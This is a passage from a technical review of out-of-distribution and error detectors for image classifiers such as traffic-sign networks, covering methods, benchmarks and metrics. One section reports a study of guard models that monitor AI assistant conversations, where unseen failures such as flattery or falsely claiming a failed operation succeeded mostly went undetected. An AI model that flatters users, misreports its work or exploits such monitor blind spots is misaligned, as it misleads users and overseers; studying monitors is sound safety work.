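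If general overconfidence scales up all the logits, it also scales up the distances, and fitting the curves removes much of the effect. A poorly learned class is more difficult, because its logits may vary so widely that almost any input fits the curve. A rare sign also provides few of the large distances needed to fit its curve.

### ODIN

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2018, uses confidence as its score but changes it in two ways. First, it divides the logits by a temperature T, which is often far higher than the temperature that would calibrate the classifier. When T is very large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so the confidence for K classes is approximately

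(1/K) · (1 + (max z − mean z)/T)

The order of the images then depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. This difference is 5.67, 5.67 and 3.07 for the three inputs in the table, so ODIN's temperature cannot separate the first two.

The second change is to the image. ODIN computes how each pixel affects the confidence and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

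x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S is the confidence at temperature T. The network then classifies x′, and its new confidence is the detector score. The method works because the same small change usually raises confidence more for in-distribution images than for outliers. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) reports the same effect with its own score.

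ODIN could reveal insufficient learning where the classifier clearly favours one class but its confidence barely changes with the details of the image. If the network relies on a shortcut, however, ODIN's changes to the pixels can strengthen the misleading feature and raise the score further. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature T, so retuning T can cancel general overconfidence or underconfidence, but not a mixture of the two.

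The method needs no retraining, but it requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass for each image. According to Liu, Lochman and Zach, developers also need outliers to tune T. A temperature that works for advertisements may not suit rare signs. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu and colleagues (2020) developed a version that does not need outliers, and found that such methods performed very differently on new classes than on other kinds of shift.

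### Filters that need retraining

DeVries and Taylor add a second output to the network, called a confidence branch. From the features, it computes a number c between 0 and 1. During training, a low c gives the network a hint by moving its probabilities towards the correct answer:

p′ₖ = c · pₖ + (1 − c) · yₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If p′ is the adjusted probability of the correct class, the loss is

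−log p′ − λ · log c

The second term penalizes hints, so they lower the loss only on images that the network would otherwise get badly wrong. The best value for a single image is c = λ/((1 + λ)(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1, where p is the original probability of the correct class. With λ = 0.5, the best c is 0.42 for an image with p = 0.2, and 1 for any image with p above two thirds. On the road nobody supplies the correct answer, so the branch has to estimate from the features whether the network is likely to be wrong.

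DeVries and Taylor found that the branch's output c often drifted to 1 for every image, so they adjusted λ throughout training to keep the average penalty near a fixed budget. They also gave hints only half the time, because the network could otherwise use them to avoid learning difficult cases.

The branch could reveal kinds of image that the network still misclassifies during training. It is unlikely to reveal a shortcut or a memorised label, because the network classifies those training images correctly. Overfitting, which contributes to overconfidence, also removes the errors that the branch learns from. When the network overfitted, the branch began to give low values to easy images. DeVries and Taylor used random crops, flips and masks to keep some training images difficult.

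Other filters need outliers during training. Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022), in *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, add a margin entropy loss to the training of a network that finds aircraft and other objects in pictures taken from the air:

loss = max(m + H_known − H_outlier, 0)

H_known and H_outlier are the average entropies for known objects and outliers, and m is the required margin between them. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.5 and m is 0.4, the loss is 0.2. If the average for known objects stays at 0.3, the loss becomes zero when the average for outliers reaches 0.7, so training does not push the outliers' probabilities all the way to uniform. After training, the detector applies two thresholds to ordinary confidence, treating low values as background, middle values as unknown objects and high values as known objects.

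Blei and colleagues trained a network on about 12,000 real objects and 692 computer-generated outliers. Their measure of how well the network separated unknown objects from known ones rose from 0.18 to 0.56, and the network found known objects no worse than before. But the outliers in the test were also computer-generated, though from different 3D models, so the network may partly have learned to recognise artificial images.

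Liu, Owens and colleagues use outliers to train the energy score itself. They add a loss that penalises low scores for in-distribution images and high scores for outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with outlier exposure, which trains the network to assign equal probability to every class when it is given an outlier. With a threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network accepted 33% of outliers before energy training and 3% afterwards, compared with 9% when it was trained with outlier exposure instead.

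Both methods lower confidence on inputs that resemble the chosen outliers. They could reveal a learning failure only if the affected inputs look more like those outliers than like the familiar signs. They could also make the network underconfident, for example on a rare sign that resembles round advertisements among the outliers. If the network is already overconfident on inputs unlike the outliers, the additional training may not correct that error.

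### Filter or wrapper?

The division between filters and wrappers is sometimes arbitrary. In the part of their survey on learning failures, Hodge and colleagues list confidence, maximum logit and energy as filters but generalized entropy as a wrapper, even though it uses the same probabilities as confidence and involves no second model. They describe generalized entropy as a score for any trained softmax classifier, which is equally true of confidence. They also list a comparison of confidence, maximum logit and energy under wrappers, and classify ODIN as a filter but Generalized ODIN as a wrapper.

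OpenMax is harder to classify as a filter or a wrapper. Hodge and colleagues list it as a filter because it changes the network's last layer, but its class averages and distance curves form a small statistical model beside the classifier. Hodge and colleagues classify the Mahalanobis distance method, which also measures distances from class averages, as a wrapper. The confidence branch is a filter when developers train it together with the network, but it would be closer to a wrapper if they trained it later on a finished network's features.

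Generalized entropy is more accurately called a filter than a wrapper. The distinction matters in a safety argument because Hodge and colleagues credit wrappers with independent judgements, and generalized entropy is not independent of the classifier. If a learning failure gives the wrong sign a probability of nearly 1, both confidence and generalized entropy will rate the prediction as familiar.

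*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical classification, grouping detectors by whether they use logits, altered activations or weights, features, or both features and logits. This grouping makes it clearer which faults two detectors are likely to share.

### Results on recent benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 show that none of these scores is reliable, although most looked promising when researchers introduced them. In 2020, the energy score reduced the share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 33%. In 2023, generalized entropy performed best on ImageNet among the scores that need only a network's outputs.

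Krumpl and colleagues photographed 3.1 million objects, mostly food, in an industrial sorting machine. They trained two types of network on four tasks, such as telling 12 kinds of wheat apart, and tested 22 detectors. The outliers included other foods, objects such as glass and stones, unrelated photographs and artificial images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. They tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, some of them recent.

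The table gives the percentage of outliers that each filter wrongly accepted when its threshold kept 95% or 99% of in-distribution images. The ImageNet figures are averages over the eight classifiers. A dash means the researchers did not test the method.

| Filter | Sorting machine, 95% kept | Sorting machine, 99% kept | ImageNet, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 62 | 81 | 78 |
| Maximum logit | 54 | 72 | 74 |
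| Energy | 54 | 71 | 73 |
| Generalized entropy | 50 | 68 | 75 |
| ReAct | 52 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenMax | 32 | 71 | – |
| ODIN | 34 | 49 | – |

The sorting-machine classifiers were 93 to 96% accurate and well calibrated on known classes, with an ECE below 0.05, but their confidence did not detect unknown classes well. At the stricter threshold, the energy detector accepted two thirds of the unrelated photographs, although these looked nothing like food in a sorting machine.

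Energy accepted fewer outliers than confidence in both benchmarks, but it did worse on AUROC, another common measure. AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. In the sorting-machine benchmark, AUROC was 81% for confidence, 75% for energy and 82% for generalized entropy. On ImageNet, the averages were 74%, 73% and 76%, respectively.

One possible explanation is that ambiguous images of known classes have low confidence, so a threshold that keeps 95% of known images must be low and lets in many outliers. Energy scores for these ambiguous images are often high, which allows a stricter threshold. This helps to reject unknown objects but makes it harder to find errors on known signs. Neither benchmark tested how well these scores rank such errors.

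OpenMax was among the best detectors in the sorting-machine benchmark when the threshold kept 95% of known images, but only average when it kept 99%. ODIN remained the best of these filters at 99%, but it performed much better on one type of network than on the other. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned the methods that needed tuning on a separate set of non-food outliers, and developers may not have such a set.

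ReAct's effect depended even more on the network. On ImageNet, adding ReAct to the energy score raised the share of outliers accepted from 89% to 97% for ResNet50, an older network. For five of the other seven classifiers, the share changed by less than one percentage point. ReAct may still help a particular network, but its average result is a poor reason to use it.

Detectors that use features from inside the network did better. The best one in the sorting-machine benchmark accepted 14% of outliers when set to keep 95% of known images, and 23% when set to keep 99%. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where every combination of these classifiers and detectors accepted at least 64% of outliers.

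### Choosing a filter

The choice of filter depends first on how much access developers have to the network and whether they can retrain it. All the filters below also need in-distribution images to set a threshold.

| Filter | Works on a finished network | What it uses | Additional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, entropy, generalized entropy | Yes | Probabilities | None |
| Maximum logit, energy | Yes | Logits | None |
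| ReAct | Yes | Features and last-layer weights | In-distribution images |
| OpenMax | Yes | Logits | Labelled training images |
| ODIN | Yes | Logits and gradients | Outliers for tuning |
| Confidence branch | No | Features | Training images that the network gets wrong |
| Margin entropy loss, energy training | No | Probabilities or logits | Outliers for training |

If a supplier provides only the probabilities, generalized entropy is a reasonable first choice for detecting unknown objects. It did better than confidence in both 2026 benchmarks, whether measured by the number of accepted outliers or by AUROC. Developers should still compare it with confidence on their own classifier, especially if the supplier used label smoothing.

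If the logits are available, recording both confidence and energy is useful because a detector that uses only one of these scores would miss one of two cases. A sign with high confidence but unusually low energy may belong to a type that the network learned too little about, while one with low confidence but high energy may show two classes that the network cannot distinguish.

ReAct, OpenMax and ODIN have more settings than the simpler scores, and their results vary more between networks. They are worth the extra work only if they find more failures than the simpler scores when tested on the car's own classifier. ODIN's extra passes must also fit into the time the car has to react.

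Retraining makes sense mainly when developers are still working on the network and have suitable examples. Retraining produces a new classifier, which may be overconfident or underconfident on different signs from the old one. Developers therefore have to measure its calibration again for each class and condition before they use the new score.

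## Wrappers: a second model placed around the classifier

To assess the classifier's predictions, some wrappers measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Others learn to predict the classifier's mistakes, and others compare signals from several of its layers.

### Distance from the class averages

The best-known wrapper is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) sets out its formulas. Developers run the labelled training images through the finished network, record the features, and average them within each class k to get a class mean μₖ. They then subtract from each image's features the mean of its class. From these differences they compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a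 new image with features h, the score is

score = −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a higher score again means a more familiar image.

Suppose two features vary independently with variances 4 and 1, and a class has its mean at (0, 0). The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at an ordinary distance of 4 from the mean. The Mahalanobis formula divides each squared difference by the variance of that feature, giving 16/4 = 4 for the first point and 16/1 = 16 for the second. The second point is much less typical of the class because the second feature rarely differs that much from its mean.

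All classes share one covariance matrix, which helps with rare signs. A sign with 200 training images may have fewer images than there are features, so a matrix computed from those images alone would have no inverse. But sharing assumes that the features of every sign vary in the same way. If pictures of a rare sign vary more than pictures of other signs, the detector may flag many correct predictions. *Igeood* (2022) notes that even the shared matrix often lacks an inverse, in which case developers use the pseudo-inverse instead.

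The Mahalanobis detector can find some errors that the network makes with high confidence. In the earlier shortcut example, the network calls a roadworks sign in front of trees a deer sign with confidence 0.973. The image's symbol and background features are (−1, 2), while the class means are (1, 2) for deer signs and (−1, −2) for roadworks signs. If each feature has a variance of 0.25 within a class, the squared distance is 16 from the deer mean and 64 from the roadworks mean. If the features are also normally distributed, only about one deer sign in 3,000 would be that far from the deer mean, so the detector would probably flag the image. The detector doesn't use the weights of the network's last layer, which give the symbol little influence.

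A wrapper that measures distance to the class means would not help with a network that ignores the digits on speed limit signs. The class means for "30" and "80" would nearly coincide, and a misread sign would be close to both.

Real features do not follow the normal distributions that the method assumes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined an ImageNet classifier with 87.1% accuracy and found that the lengths of its feature vectors varied strongly between and within classes, which made the detector worse. The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), this version has no settings to tune. However, it discards the length, which may show that the network responded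 weakly to an image, so the energy score is worth recording as well.

*MahaVar* (2026) also considers how much an image's distances to the class means differ from one another. A familiar sign should be close to one mean and far from the rest.

### Nearest neighbours and density

A class mean can be misleading. If half the pictures of a sign were taken in daytime and half at night, their features may form two clusters with the mean in the empty space between them. A Mahalanobis detector would rate an image whose features fall in that space as very familiar.

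A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and computes the distance from a new image's features to the k nearest stored features. It needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

A variant called Trust Score does use labels. It divides the input's distance to the nearest non-predicted class by its distance to the predicted class. If the input is 6 from the nearest non-predicted class and 2 from the predicted class, the score is 3. If those distances are swapped, the score is 0.33 and the prediction is doubtful.

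*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) objects that distances become less meaningful when there are many features. In its tests, Trust Score ranked errors worse than plain confidence did on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) found that Trust Score did better than confidence on the same dataset. It suggests that the results may differ because Qiu and Miikkulainen computed distances between logits, of which there are only ten, while Corbière and colleagues used a larger set of features.

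An isolation forest looks for sparse regions without measuring distances. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020) fits one to the last convolutional layer of a trained network. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the training images at a random value of that feature, and then splits each part again in the same way. An unusual image tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If P is the number of splits an image passes through, averaged over the trees, and P_avg is the average for training images, then

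score = 0.5 − 2^(−P/P_avg)

An image with an average number of splits scores 0, and one with half as many scores −0.21. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) points out that the computation an isolation forest needs grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset, a major advantage over nearest-neighbour methods.

The local outlier factor compares the density of training images around a new image with the density around its neighbours. Suppose that pictures of a common sign are typically 1 apart in feature space, while those of a rare sign are 5 apart. An image 5 away from the nearest pictures of the common sign is then unusual, but an image 5 away from the nearest pictures of the rare sign is normal. A nearest-neighbour detector with one threshold would treat the two images alike.

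Hodge and colleagues report that Luan and colleagues fitted both kinds of detector to a network's hidden layers and got the best results with the local outlier factor.

All these detectors need only in-distribution images. None learns which predictions were wrong, so they may flag an unusual image that the model classifies correctly and accept an ordinary-looking one that it misclassifies.

### Learning to predict errors

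Other wrappers learn from the classifier's record of right and wrong predictions. Corbière and colleagues built one called ConfidNet, which estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier reads an 80 sign as "50" with probability 0.98 and gives "80" only 0.01, its confidence is 0.98, but the value ConfidNet is trained to estimate is 0.01.

If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong; for 43 signs, that limit is 0.023. Between the two limits the prediction can be right or wrong, although Corbière and colleagues observed very little overlap in practice.

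To estimate this probability for new images, developers freeze the classifier and attach a small network of five layers to its features. They train it to output a number ĉ between 0 and 1 that minimises

average of (ĉ − p)²

where p is the true-class probability of each labelled image. They can then copy the classifier's earlier layers and train the copy further for this task, while the original continues to make the predictions. ConfidNet resembles DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, but developers train it after the classifier is finished.

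### Why an accurate classifier teaches little

An error predictor needs errors to learn from, and a large network makes few on its training images. With 40,000 training images and a training accuracy of 99.9%, it makes 40 errors, fewer than one per class if there are 43 classes of sign. For nearly all the other images, the true-class probability is close to 1, so a wrapper could fit the data quite well by always outputting 1. The 40 errors may also be atypical, for example because some of the images are mislabeled.

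Held-out images give a more realistic sample of errors, but a smaller one. If the classifier gets 97% of 5,000 held-out images right, it makes 150 errors, or three to four per sign. Setting aside more images would leave fewer for training the classifier.

Corbière and colleagues compared fitting ConfidNet to the training images with fitting it to a held-out tenth. They measured the share of flagged predictions that were wrong, averaged over thresholds. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, this share fell from 57% with training images to 33% with held-out ones. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the held-out set contained far fewer errors.

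On CIFAR-100 the results were almost equal, at 73.7% and 73.9%. The classifier got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. That would mean about 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images. Developers should therefore count the errors in each set before deciding which to use. They also need further images to set the threshold and test the result, because a wrapper can also overfit.

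Qiu and Miikkulainen's wrapper, RED, makes better use of a small number of errors by correcting the classifier's confidence instead of replacing it. For each labelled example, RED subtracts the confidence from a target of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A prediction with confidence 0.98 therefore gives +0.02 if right and −0.98 if wrong. RED fits a Gaussian process to these differences. This is a model that predicts a value for a new input mainly from the most similar known examples and also estimates its own uncertainty. RED measures similarity as the sum of two parts, one for the raw inputs and one for the classifier's probabilities.

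Suppose a new prediction also has confidence 0.98 and resembles several past errors. If the Gaussian process predicts a correction of −0.40, the new score is 0.58. If the input resembles none of the examples, the correction is close to zero and the score stays near 0.98, but the estimated uncertainty is high. Developers therefore have to look at both numbers, because a low score suggests an error of a known kind and high uncertainty suggests an unfamiliar input.

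Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets, fitting it to the classifier's training and validation data. RED ranked errors significantly better than the classifier's confidence did on 87 of them and significantly worse on none. The improvement was larger when there were few errors to learn from, but RED cannot be used if the classifier made no errors on either set.

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, a wrapper that computes nine uncertainty measures for each prediction. Two are confidence and entropy. Others check whether different classifiers agree with the prediction, whether the classifier gives the same answer for the 19 nearest known examples, and how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, can reproduce the input. A random forest of 30 decision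 trees, trained with errors from other classifiers, then predicts from these measures whether the prediction is wrong.

The researchers trained this forest on more than 13 million predictions that eight types of classifier made on 29 datasets. A developer can therefore use it without first collecting errors from a new classifier, although several of the measures need the new task's training data.

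SPROUT was tested on four other datasets. On one of them, logistic regression got 22.63% of its predictions wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions, including every error, so it rejected almost no correct ones. It did less well with a decision tree on another dataset. It halved the errors, but only 60% of the predictions it rejected were wrong, and the correct answers it let through made up 80.2% of all predictions, down from 85.2% without SPROUT.

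Most of the datasets were tables of numbers, such as records of network traffic, and Zoppi and colleagues did not test the kind of image networks a car would use. The forest may have learned patterns that do not apply to photographs. Part of the gain may also come from XGBoost, a strong classifier for tables, which SPROUT runs as a check. If XGBoost is much more accurate than the classifier it checks, it may be simpler to use XGBoost's predictions directly.

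### Combining several layers

A network's early layers may respond to details that its last hidden layer no longer distinguishes. Lee and colleagues therefore extended their detector to compute a Mahalanobis score in each of several layers, and weighted the scores using a logistic regression fitted to in-distribution images and outliers. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no outliers. It fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around familiar data, to each of several layers and uses a rule to choose the best layer for each input.

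*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that compares the whole sequence of layers with its usual pattern. MACS also needs only the labelled training images. It compresses the signals in each chosen layer to a short list of numbers and groups similar lists into clusters. The classes of the training images in each cluster show which classes that cluster usually indicates, so each layer gives its own class probabilities for a new image. MACS compares these with the average pattern for the predicted class, which it computes from training images that the classifier classified correctly with high confidence.

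Suppose there are two signs and three layers. For images of "50", the layers usually give that sign probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. For a new image that the classifier calls "50", they give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The middle layer now gives the other sign a higher probability, and the similarity between the new probabilities and the usual ones falls to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The final confidence would not reveal this disagreement.

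Capelli and colleagues analysed 13 layers of one CIFAR-100 classifier and 25 layers of another, a vision transformer. Plain confidence was better overall at separating right from wrong predictions, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90 for the two networks, compared with 0.83 and 0.87 for MACS. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, MACS accepted slightly fewer errors, letting through 63% and 55% of them, compared with 65% and 57% for plain confidence. The MACS score was also underconfident, so it needs recalibrating before developers read it as a probability.

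The study also shows that a wrapper can fail when it is fitted to the wrong outliers. On the vision transformer, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector separated CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places with an AUROC of 0.99 when the researchers had fitted it to such photographs. When they fitted it to pictures of house numbers instead, the AUROC fell to 0.03, which means the detector nearly always rated a photograph of a place as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image. A version that used only the last layer, and no outliers for fitting, reached 0.97. On the older network, changing the outliers made no difference in this test.

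### How independent are wrappers?

The independent judgement that Hodge and colleagues credit to wrappers is limited by the information the second algorithm receives. If the last hidden layer in the deer example held only the background feature, a roadworks sign in front of trees would have exactly the average features of a deer sign. A Mahalanobis detector, or any other detector that uses only that layer, would then rate the sign as perfectly familiar. ConfidNet has the same limitation if it reads only the classifier's features. Training a copy of the earlier layers could recover the missing detail, although the copy starts from the classifier's weights.

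How independent RED is of the classifier depends on which inputs developers give it. On tabular data, it compares the raw inputs as well as the classifier's probabilities. In their image experiments, Qiu and Miikkulainen gave it only the classifier's logits, so two different photographs with the same logits would get the same score, even if the classifier was right about one and wrong about the other.

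A wrapper that takes the image itself as input, or uses a separately trained network, can detect details that the classifier discarded. But if all its training pictures of deer signs have trees in the background, it may learn the same shortcut as the classifier and rely on the trees. It therefore helps to give the wrapper different training images as well as a different design.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures of how different two classifiers are. Disagreement is the share of inputs for which their predictions differ, and double fault is the share that both get wrong. Suppose two sign classifiers each have an error rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of images. If the measured double fault is 3%, the second classifier correctly reads only 40% of the signs that the first one misreads. Comparing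 their predictions could reveal more of the first classifier's errors than that only if the two sometimes gave different wrong answers.

Khokhar and colleagues also tested checkers that reject an input without using information from the main classifier. On network traffic records that included unknown attacks, a decision tree had an error rate of 12.3%. Rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.8 removed none of these errors, because no prediction's confidence was that low. A checker built from a different kind of tree ensemble removed 79% of them, but it rejected 22% of all inputs, and the decision tree had classified more than half of the rejected inputs correctly.

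The same checker did much worse with another main classifier, naive Bayes, which had an error rate of 26.9%. The checker again rejected 22% of inputs but removed only 6% of the errors. Naive Bayes had classified about 93% of the rejected inputs correctly. An independent detector may therefore find inputs that are difficult or unusual in some way but miss the ones that the main classifier gets wrong.

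### A guard model with a detector

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested how much a detector can add to a classifier. They used guard models, which classify conversations with an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. They trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out certain types of failure. They then tested the models on seven sets of these unseen failures, such as an assistant that flatters the user excessively or pretends that a failed operation succeeded.

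They combined the guard model with two detectors. One computes the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's last hidden layer. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case one trained on safe conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ · detector score

where higher values mean that a conversation is more suspicious. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and used none of the unseen failures to choose it. They set each threshold so that the system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

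The guard model alone detected 38.8% of the unseen failures, averaged over the seven sets. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised this to 44.8%, and adding both detectors raised it to 45.7%, which still left more than half undetected. For insecure computer code, the Mahalanobis detector raised the share only from 0% to 1.8%. In one family of models, however, the best combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or outperformed a guard model about 20 times larger without a detector.

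Feng and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether independence helps. An ensemble of five guard models detected only 37.1% of the failures, because their outputs were highly correlated. The features of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and the Mahalanobis detector helped most with failures whose features lay far from that line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other failures looked familiar because the guard model had discarded distinctions that did not matter for its training task. But the detector worked better with the guard model's own features than with those of a language model without this training, so more independent features are not always more useful.

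Reading the guard model's features did not prevent irrelevant alarms either. When the researchers translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model and the Mahalanobis detector together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%, while average detection of the unseen failures stayed at 44.8%. A change of camera lens could cause similar irrelevant alarms in a traffic-sign detector.

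### Time, data and upkeep

The table compares what the main wrappers need. The work on each image comes on top of running the classifier.

| Wrapper | What it reads | Data for fitting | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Labelled training images | One distance per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Training images | Search through stored images |
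| Isolation forest | Features | Training images | One path through each tree |
| Local outlier factor | Features | Training images | Search and density comparison |
| ConfidNet | Features or image | Labelled images, some misclassified | A small network, or a second large one |
| RED | Raw input and probabilities, or logits | Labelled examples, some misclassified | Comparison with known examples |
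| SPROUT | Raw input, probabilities and other classifiers | Task data, plus errors from many tasks | Several classifiers and a neighbour search |
| MACS | Several layers | Labelled training images | Compression and clustering in each layer |

For a traffic-sign classifier with 300 features, the Mahalanobis detector stores 43 class means and one matrix, about 100,000 numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector that keeps 40,000 training images stores 12 million numbers. The difference matters more for road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. Corbière and colleagues had to drop most of the training pixels before they could run Trust Score on such scenes.

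The check on neighbouring examples is one of SPROUT's slowest measures, and it contributed least to its decisions. In the random forest, it had an importance of 0.004 out of a total of 1 for all measures. The measures that compare predictions from other classifiers had a combined importance of 0.87. A developer with limited computing time could therefore leave out the neighbour check first, then test whether the wrapper still finds as many errors.

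Retraining the classifier changes its features, so developers must refit every wrapper that uses them and set its threshold again. For an error predictor, they must also collect a new set of errors from the retrained classifier. A wrapper that uses only the image doesn't need refitting, but developers must still check whether its alarms match the new classifier's errors.

A harmless change, such as a new camera lens, can also trigger an alarm on every image. Developers can then add some of those images to the detector's training data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili. They should first check that the classifier identifies signs correctly through the new lens, because after that training the detector will stop flagging such images whether the predictions are right or wrong.

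## Testing whether a detector finds the classifier's errors

Most OOD benchmarks mix the classifier's ordinary test images with images from another source, such as pictures of house numbers, and measure how well a detector separates the two. They do not test whether the detector finds the classifier's errors. A learning failure produces wrong predictions inside the operating domain, so a detector can score very well on such a benchmark and still miss the failure completely.

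### Outlier labels and failure labels

Developers can label a test image in two ways. An outlier label records whether the image came from a different distribution than the training data, and a failure label records whether the classifier's prediction was wrong. If a classifier trained on European signs is given a Chinese sign, the two labels agree, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. They disagree when it correctly classifies a sign in fog or misclassifies an ordinary sign.

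Suppose a classifier misreads 27 of the 900 clear images in a test set and 40 of the 100 foggy ones, and a detector flags every foggy image and no clear one. If the developers label foggy images as out-of-distribution, the detector scores perfectly. If they instead label each image by whether the classifier misreads it, the detector finds only 40 of the 67 errors, and 60 of its 100 alarms are false. It misses all 27 errors on clear images, where a fault such as ignoring the digits on speed limit signs would show up.

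Guérin and colleagues measured this effect on real networks. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of outliers. Three sets contained images of new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images with small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 tests. Because they knew which images were outliers, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

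Even when the outliers were new classes, this perfect detector had a median recall below 0.93, so in at least half of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for altered and attacked images. Precision, the share of flagged predictions that were wrong, was 1 for new classes but much lower for the other outliers, because the networks classified many of them correctly.

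A recall near 0.93 also makes the detector look better than it is, because recall rises with the share of outliers in the test. The classifier gets every image of a new class wrong, and the perfect detector finds all of these errors. If only 1% of the signs a car encounters belong to new classes, and the classifier misreads 3% of the rest, the same detector finds about a quarter of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the detectors against outlier labels or failure labels. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside the range stored for the predicted class, clearly found the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding outliers. When they fitted it only to training images that the network had classified correctly, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77,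 with almost no loss of precision.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

AUROC, which the filter benchmarks used, can be computed with either outlier labels or failure labels. With failure labels, it is the chance that the detector scores a random correct prediction higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A detector whose scores carry no information about correctness gets 0.5. The fog detector has an AUROC of 1 with outlier labels and 0.77 with failure labels.

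The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, describes a single threshold, and its meaning depends on what counts as positive. If correct predictions are the positives, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that it also accepts. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a 110-layer network that was right on 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and had an FPR95 of 43% with plain confidence. The threshold would accept about 250 of the roughly 570 errors among 10,000 images, and the error rate would fall from 5.7% for all predictions to 2.7% for accepted ones.

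Some researchers count errors or outliers as the positives instead. The threshold then flags 95% of the errors, and FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that it flags by mistake. Lower is better in both versions, so a reader could easily compare two figures that measure different things. A third version, used in OOD benchmarks, counts all in-distribution images as positives, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

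AUROC also does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. That is fine when developers compare detectors on the same trained network. But a method that retrains the network can raise AUROC just by adding errors that are easy to detect.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's ranking. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. As developers lower the threshold, coverage rises to 1, where selective risk equals the classifier's overall error rate.

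The area under this curve, AURC, summarises it in one number. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes calculating it by ranking the predictions by score, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. A lower AURC is better. Suppose five predictions, from the highest score to the lowest, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong.

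| Predictions accepted | Last one accepted | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.16 |

The AURC is 0.197. If the first error moves one place down, the risk at three accepted predictions falls from 0.333 to 0 and the other risks stay the same, so the AURC falls to 0.13. This is the lowest possible AURC with two errors in five predictions. Some studies report the excess over this minimum, called e-AURC, which is 0.067 for the original order.

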